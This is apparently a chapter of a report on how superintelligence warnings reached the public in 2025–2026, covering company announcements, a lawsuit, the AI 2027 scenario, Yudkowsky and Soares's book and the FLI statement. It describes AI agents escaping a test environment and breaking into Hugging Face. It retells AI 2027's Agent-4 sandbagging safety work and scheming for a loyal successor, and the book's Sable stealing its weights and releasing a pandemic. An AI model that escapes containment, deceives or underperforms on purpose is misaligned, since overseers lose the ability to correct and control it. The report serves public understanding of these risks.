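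The companies also argue that if superintelligence is coming anyway, it is better for careful developers to build it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalled that the company sought far more computing power than planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. Altman held that releasing systems gradually gives society time to adapt and gives developers experience that makes the technology safer. But every company can claim to be more careful than the others, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to go slower. Suleyman set up a superintelligence team while warning that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and that companies and governments would have to coordinate.

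### Is talk of superintelligence marketing?

Many critics thought the public should not take these announcements at face value. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) called the June essay a classic case of Altman hyping AGI while playing down its arrival. Ars Technica later compared such statements to "hustles" and "pitches". A company that needs enormous sums for chips and power has a financial interest in seeming close to such a valuable invention. In September 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and promised to explain later how the company would pay for it. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that Meta's investors saw superintelligence as a way to improve the company's products and sell more advertising.

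Warning that a product might end the world can also advertise it, because the warning implies that the product is powerful. Such warnings can help companies with regulators too. In its November statement, OpenAI called superintelligence potentially catastrophic but also argued that almost all uses of today's AI should face little additional regulation. Its reasoning was that present systems resemble ordinary technology, while the dangerous ones would need close cooperation with governments.

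Critics who called the companies' claims hype were right that the companies had something to sell. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, which took the June essay seriously, still described it as an attempt to persuade. But critics also implied that the forecasts were inflated, and events have gone against them. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, argued nine days after the essay that new research already supported Altman's claim about AI improving itself. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, as Mills (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. OpenAI's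 forecast for 2026 was much too cautious, though superintelligence has still not arrived.

Other critics complained that Altman was not alarming enough. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the essay but objected that it tries to convince readers everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. The two complaints are compatible, since a chief executive raising money may well want the public to think the technology is both enormously important and in good hands.

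Public concern depends less on whether Altman meant what he said than on whether people believed him. People who took the announcements for a sales pitch had little reason to worry about superintelligence. Suspicion of hype may therefore have limited the effect of the announcements in 2025. If so, that limit would weaken as the forecasts came true.

### The warnings reach a court in 2026

The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into the platform of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pachocki wrote in September that the agents had respected a ban on manipulating humans but had gone against their training in other ways. He concluded that no company had learned to control AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and called for international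 coordination. His strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people would need powerful AI to protect them from other AI.

Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about AI threats in 2026. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accused them of warning about dangers after spending years fighting the rules that might have reduced those dangers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

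On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that the groups have had to divert resources to deal with the harm. The practices they call unlawful include developing AGI or superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). If the court agreed, pursuing the goal that Altman and Zuckerberg announced in 2025 would be an illegal business practice in California. As of the day after the filing, the court had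 not ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' own words. The plaintiffs say the defendants "are not wrong" about the danger, then quote Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk of SpaceX, along with a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Unlike critics who dismiss such warnings as hype, the plaintiffs need the judge to believe that the executives meant what they said. A company could weaken the case against it by calling its old warnings exaggerated, but that would do some damage to its reputation for honesty.

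Twelve days later Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

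## The AI 2027 scenario

Altman and Zuckerberg told the public that superintelligence was coming but described few of the steps between a chatbot and a machine that outperforms everyone. AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, describes those steps in a month-by-month story. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027 for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded.

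Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His forecasting record was a large part of the project's appeal. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a forecast that anticipated US controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason by writing out their steps. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) lists among his errors a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came. Alexander, a well-known blogger, turned the team's material into a readable story. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

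### From coding agents to a 6–4 vote

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 AI agents bungle ordinary errands but are useful to programmers. OpenBrain focuses on models that speed up AI research itself, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. Each model helps build the next. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals it in February, and both governments start to treat AI as an arms race. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

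Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain also tried to reward honesty, but outside a few checkable areas nobody could tell an honest answer from one that merely looked honest, so the training rewarded both. Agent-4's goals become continuing its research and gaining influence, and it treats its rules as a hindrance. It does not need to escape, because OpenBrain is relying on it to develop its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose.

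In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace deal that is secretly a bargain between themselves, and their joint successor covers much of the world with robot factories. Most diseases are cured and poverty ends, but in mid-2030 the AI kills everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

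In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It builds a weaker replacement that has to reason in English that people can read. To keep OpenBrain ahead of China, the president makes the company's American rivals sell it most of their computing power. A small group of humans stays in control. Alexander expected power to end up with a "double-digit number" of technology oligarchs and officials, and called the result "technofeudalism".

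### How a century of research shrinks to a year

The scenario rests on two forecasts, one of when AI takes over coding and one of how fast it improves afterwards. For the second, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones and estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help or extra computing power. It also gives each milestone a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks humans alone would need to match one week of progress on algorithms made with AI.

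| Milestone | Date in the story | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

Take the first gap. With a constant multiplier of 5, four years of research would take 48/5 months, or 9.6 months. But the AI improves along the way, so the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25. Suppose it climbs evenly as the research advances. It then averages about 7.5 over the first year's worth of research, 12.5 over the second, 17.5 over the third and 22.5 over the fourth, and the whole gap takes

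12/7.5 + 12/12.5 + 12/17.5 + 12/22.5 ≈ 3.8 months

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave about 0.3 years. It also allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human research, and the median forecast was that AI would close them in roughly one year. That forecast depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 5, the same research would take nearly 24 years.

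The authors were open about how little they knew. Their 80% range for the last gap was 2.4 to a million years of human research. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The March 2027 date was also a guess. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave three median years for a superhuman coder: 2030 from Lifland, 2028 from Nikola Jurkovic and 2033 from a group of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

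The team chose the name "AI 2027" because they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI. That year can be earlier than the median if many things might cause delays. In a follow-up post, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the team gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely enough to include in the story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team could imagine, but many readers didn't. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected.

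### Sloths, bottlenecks and advertising

One of the two models for the superhuman coder extended a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take skilled humans. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes and assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that the doublings would speed up, each taking 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so counting from March 2025, the model reaches any level of skill by the end of 2028, whatever the initial task length.

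Peter Johnson, who spotted the problem, joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty", but replied that the assumption was meant for recent AI, where the trend did seem to be speeding up, and that its second model relied on the assumption much less. In May 2025 Lifland revised the first model, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029.

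This is a serious objection to the model, but a weaker one to the general forecast. FutureSearch expected superhuman coders later than *AI 2027* did, and in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* it gave a significant probability that something outside the models would greatly delay them. Its median forecast was still 2033, which would be alarming if the rest of the scenario held.

The rest of the scenario depends on compounding. The writer Steve Newman called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much speeding up the other parts can help. If a tenth of AI research can't go any faster, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. In reply, the AI Futures Project endorsed a comment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best humans at every part of research,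 no such tenth is left. The remaining constraint would be computing power for experiments, which Greenblatt conceded "could be very important".

*When Decades Become Days* shows what it would take to get around that constraint. AI could speed up research 2,500-fold by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of all experiments, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The forecast depends on something like all four of these improvements, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement.

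The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are therefore the weakest numbers in the forecast, though the scenario could still play out more slowly without them. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the 19-year gap would take about nine months and the 95-year gap just under four years. Superintelligence would then follow the superhuman coder by about five years instead of one. People would have more time to notice a misaligned system, but hardly enough to remove the concern.

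Altman's essays were suspected of being marketing, and the same suspicion applies to AI 2027. The scenario presents a leading lab, OpenBrain, as the most important organization on Earth, and its race with China gives real companies an excuse to hurry. Jonas Vollmer, another member of the team, works for a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. But the scenario would be strange advertising, because OpenBrain ignores its own safety staff, 60% of the public disapproves of it by July 2027, and its AI may kill everyone. AI 2027 also states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", though it could still encourage investors.

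### The forecast retreats, then returns

The authors' forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and moved to about 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would still happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though anyone who took the title literally could call the prediction a failure.

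In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either of them expected.

In July 2026 the group moved from forecasting to recommending policy and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown under the plan, and several companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thought the right policy was worth recommending even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

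The sharpest change came in November. After investigating Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of "AI 2027" on this measure. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of this by November, even with their most aggressive model. They now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

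AI now clearly speeds up AI research, which is the first step in the scenario. Whether that speed-up will compound is disputed, and the METR estimate doesn't show that it will. The estimate of 1.7 also isn't directly comparable with the table's multipliers for algorithms, because it covers all progress, including gains from extra computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions from people who had shortened their forecasts, but also from many skeptics.

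### Readers in Washington, viewers on YouTube

These revisions all came too late to affect public opinion in the spring of 2025, when the scenario was new. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

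AI 2027 reached influential people in AI, government and the media. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists have played the tabletop exercise that accompanies the scenario. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May, and Axios reported that Vice President Vance had read the scenario. This was close to the ideal audience for a document about a president's advisers failing to grasp what is coming. AI 2027 had no obvious effect on policy that year, and the administration ended 2025 with an order against state AI laws.

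*AI 2027* reached a mass audience mostly through other people's retellings. Even if a million visits to its website from around the world had each come from a different American adult, they would represent fewer than one adult in 250. If a fifth of those visitors had started to worry, national concern would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Kokotajlo also went on Glenn Beck's show and the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, and at least one YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. If five million Americans had watched and a fifth of them had started to worry, concern would have risen by about 0.4 points, which is still too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

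The scenario's timing fits the rise in concern better than its reach does. It came out between YouGov's March and June 2025 polls, over which the share of respondents worried about extinction rose from 37% to 43%, and no other event that spring was so directly about extinction. But Amodei's warning about jobs and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* came out in the same months, and the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society had begun to rise before April. Adults under 30, whose expectations worsened the most between March and August, might have learned of the scenario through YouTube, though view counts don't show viewers' ages or countries.

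There is little evidence of how often people mention the scenario, because Pew, Gallup and YouGov don't ask about it in their main questions. Trippenbach and colleagues found very few searches for "AI extinction", which suggests that few viewers looked for more information. "AI 2027" probably contributed to the spring rise in worry about extinction, but it is hard to see how it could account for most of the six-point change.

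*AI 2027* predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling, even with superhuman hackers in existence, and justified this figure by noting that climate change had just scored 1%. In the scenario, AI reaches 20% only after the whistleblower's memo appears in the *New York Times*.

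## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence would literally kill everyone, no matter who built it. In AI 2027, by contrast, humanity survived in one of the two endings. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, originally to build a superintelligence, but soon became more worried about the dangers. Nate Soares is its president. The book came out on 16 September 2025, the same day as a Senate hearing on chatbots and children.

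*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes an argument in four steps. Companies grow AI by training it instead of designing it, so nobody fully understands what the companies have made. Training doesn't reliably produce the goals that the makers want. An AI far more capable than humanity, and with different goals, would defeat humanity. Therefore, no one should build such an AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits its claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition missing from the title. It also does not predict when superintelligence will arrive, so a slow year for AI counts against the book less than it did against AI 2027.

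### Grown, not crafted

To train a modern AI model, engineers spend months running an algorithm that adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights as the model processes trillions of words. The finished weights determine what the model does, but nobody can predict its behavior by reading them. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behavior.

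Reviewers mostly accept the book's description of today's AI as grown rather than written by hand, but they disagree about what follows from it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, points out that models learn from human writing, so their values may turn out to be fairly human. A chatbot's flattery is easy to understand, because it keeps people using the product. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky was already predicting alien goals in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. If the conclusion is the same for both kinds of AI, the fact that today's AI is grown can't be much of the evidence for it.

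Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a partial answer in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that companies suppress bad behavior without understanding its causes, so it can return, for example, as soon as a user switches to Portuguese. This explains why a company would have trouble finding out what an AI's goals are, though it doesn't show that those goals will be alien.

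### Chess engines and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares say a system "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, whatever it feels. A chess engine, for example, defends its queen and sets traps as though it wants to win. They argue that training tends to produce systems that pursue goals, because training rewards success and systems that pursue goals persistently tend to succeed.

An AI's goals may not be the ones its engineers intended. Evolution favored people who survived and had children, but people crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful could acquire drives that produce helpful behavior during training but different behavior in new situations. Such an AI could harm people without hating them. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, journalist Kelsey Piper's review in The Argument, gives the example of an AI that wants the oxygen in the atmosphere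 for another purpose.

Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Bensinger accepts this difference but thinks the evolution analogy only needs to show that the path from a training target to a trained mind's final goals is complicated, and that many apparent fixes are shallow. Piper observes that current methods make some behavior reliable, since a chatbot asked for two plus two always answers four. Piper was unsure both before and after reading the book whether engineers could shape an AI's goals safely.

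Piper also says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* barely defends its premise that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and has no goals of its own. This might be possible, but AI companies are also building agents, like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's test environment.

### Could people fight back?

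*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humanity at war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and an AI can copy itself in minutes. Three chapters follow a fictional AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs a hidden copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

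Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. Better security could stop Sable from stealing its own weights, stricter laboratories could keep it from releasing a disease, and cheap AI models could read its messages for signs of a plot. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity wouldn't know how to keep those agents on its side either.

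Piper thinks the book is right on this point, and compares plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid against their parents. Even a perfect plan would need people to follow it, and people already run AI-written code without checking it. Kraus's precautions would probably work better against an AI somewhat smarter than people than against the superintelligence the book describes. How much they matter depends on whether the weaker AI comes first, and how long it takes for the superintelligence to follow.

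### What happens before superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares are at their weakest when they argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at making powerful AI safe. Engineers can test weak AIs safely, they say, but the first AI able to kill everyone will operate under new conditions, like a spacecraft tested only on Earth. Collier thinks the argument holds only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book covers in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky replied that the argument doesn't depend on a leap.

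In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he argues that superintelligence may arrive in a different world, after researchers have spent years using powerful AIs and watching them misbehave. The book's argument depends on those differences not mattering, and he finds almost no explanation in it of why they wouldn't.

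The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on Bensinger's reply, put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favored many smaller measures. He thought people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Bensinger had compared slow progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, which would improve their chances only slightly. MIRI considers present safety research insufficient, but not useless. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that.

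Nobody has answered that question well enough to justify near-certainty. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz agrees with the title, except that he would add "probably" before "dies".

In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this implausible, and was right that people would notice. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and in the same month nonprofits sued to stop AI development and many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were alarmed by their own models.

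Other critics reject the whole approach. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that the book makes an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. The company Mechanize calls the case unfalsifiable in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The final prediction can't be tested safely, but the steps leading to it can be tested, at least in part, by studying whether AIs acquire goals their makers didn't intend and whether fixes for one generation still work on the next.

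### The treaty they want

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. They suggest that monitoring might start above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Some readers interpreted this as a ban on owning more than eight, which Bensinger called a straw man. Eight chips cost around $240,000, at about $30,000 each, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

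MIRI researchers worked out the details in November. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Requires approval and monitoring |
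| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Holding more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000) | Only in monitored facilities |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up useful AI and America's lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and need political will that doesn't yet exist.

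Collier reports that mainstream safety organizations think such policies would be impossible to carry out and would ruin the world economy if anyone managed it. MacAskill fears that the proposals will make people give up, and described a potential donor, rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety, who had come to equate the field with a ban that would never happen. Yudkowsky thinks it is harder to persuade people to accept moderate proposals. According to Piper, he considers it absurd to warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies for voluntary audits.

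The case for banning superintelligence doesn't depend on the certainty expressed in the book's title. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and Piper, who agrees with only about half of the book, still thinks no company should be building superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, released five weeks after the book, called for a prohibition without claiming that everyone would otherwise die.

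### Pre-orders, blurbs and sales

MIRI planned the launch months in advance. When Soares announced the book in May, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, he said he hoped public figures would start talking about the danger, so that nobody had to discuss it "in hushed tones" any more. In July, MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) described two online events for people who pre-ordered, one of them with the blogger Tim Urban, and a competition for supporters to design advertisements. MIRI also offered support to reading groups, and told fans that buying five or ten copies was fine but that they shouldn't buy books just to inflate the sales figures.

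The book's endorsers were unusually varied, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, political strategist Steve Bannon, actor Mark Ruffalo and several former White House security officials. MIRI approached people mainly because their support would be useful, often without knowing what they thought about AI. Book covers quote only favorable readers, so the endorsements are weak evidence that the book's argument is correct. Some endorsers didn't accept the argument themselves. Retired general Jack Shanahan wrote that he was skeptical that AI's current path leads to extinction, but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

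The book reached seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on the list for hardcover nonfiction. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that the book might not have made the list without their help.

Bestseller ranks are a poor guide to sales because they depend on what else is selling that week. At one point before publication, the book had about 5,000 pre-orders. A supporter, with a chatbot's help, roughly estimated sales of 8,000 to 15,000 copies by the end of the first week. MIRI has publicized the ranks but not a sales total. In December 2025, it disclosed that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had earned.

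Reviews were split. *The Guardian* recommended the book to anyone who cares about the future, while Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, according to Wikipedia's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it "a chore to read". *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible listed it among the best books of 2025.

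Far more people encountered the book's argument secondhand than read the book. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's *Making Sense* and *Breaking Points*, among others, and MIRI (2025) counted millions of views for these interviews. An audience of that size could conceivably change a national poll, whereas a few tens of thousands of readers are too few to change one noticeably.

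### New worries or new permission to speak?

A book can make people worried or make already worried people willing to say so. An anonymous survey should detect only the first effect, since respondents can give their views privately.

National polls show little sign that worry increased. In YouGov's series, concern that AI will end the human race barely changed between June 2025 and spring 2026. None of the main survey series included a question about the book.

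Kestin and Soares report that the median risk estimate among the Harvard audience Soares addressed in March 2026 rose to 70%, although most people's estimates stayed the same. They also report that 96% of those who answered both surveys agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

There is better evidence that people spoke up. Before publication, many officials and congressional staff praised the draft to MIRI in private but wouldn't comment publicly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares took the endorsements as a sign that the world was ready to discuss the problem openly. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing, and in February he cited the book when announcing a bill on keeping AI controllable. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a public forum on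 AI's existential threat in April. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) notes that the book also came up in Britain's House of Lords.

Some of the book's effect may also have come from persuading people. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable influence on their thinking, though politicians tend to be polite to authors, and MIRI was raising money when it reported this. The public conversation also changed less than these examples suggest. A 2026 podcast with Soares, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, started from the premise that people had moved on to using AI for work and planning birthday parties.

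In December 2025 MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, but reported that the news media now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. In June 2026 MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes this will make readers who don't yet worry about extinction more open to the subject.

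By autumn 2026, MIRI had written that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It linked this to a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and a series of rogue AI incidents. It was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting".

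## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 and invited the public to sign it. The 30-word statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably". It came out five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares published their argument for a ban.

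The statement's preamble notes that many leading companies say they want to build superintelligence within a decade. It lists the concerns this raises: economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, dignity and control, national security and, last, human extinction. A retired admiral or a union organizer could therefore sign without accepting the book's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone.

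### What would end the prohibition

The institute didn't specify which scientists would have to agree, how many, or who would count them. The statement doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. The words "will be done" also require more than a technical solution. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could build a safe superintelligence and still doubt that companies racing each other would be careful.

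Public buy-in could mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a run of good opinion polls. It's also unclear whose approval counts, since a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Lagos and Chongqing too. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions. Air travel arguably has, but only after decades of flights, and the statement would rule out a similar period of use for superintelligence.

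The statement also does not explain what counts as developing superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who signed it, reads it as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, but not ordinary AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Russell's description is hard to reconcile with the statement's use of the word "prohibition".

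### Bannon, Rice and the pope's adviser

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, had been warning about it for years, so their signatures were unsurprising. The more surprising signers included Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Religious figures who signed included Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous.

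O'Brien described the inclusion of conservative signatories as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that a week earlier the White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The institute funds Transformer's publisher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone mainstream.

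The signers didn't all object to the same thing. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children, serves advertisements and turns people into "slop junkies". He said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence, but the preamble defines the term very differently.

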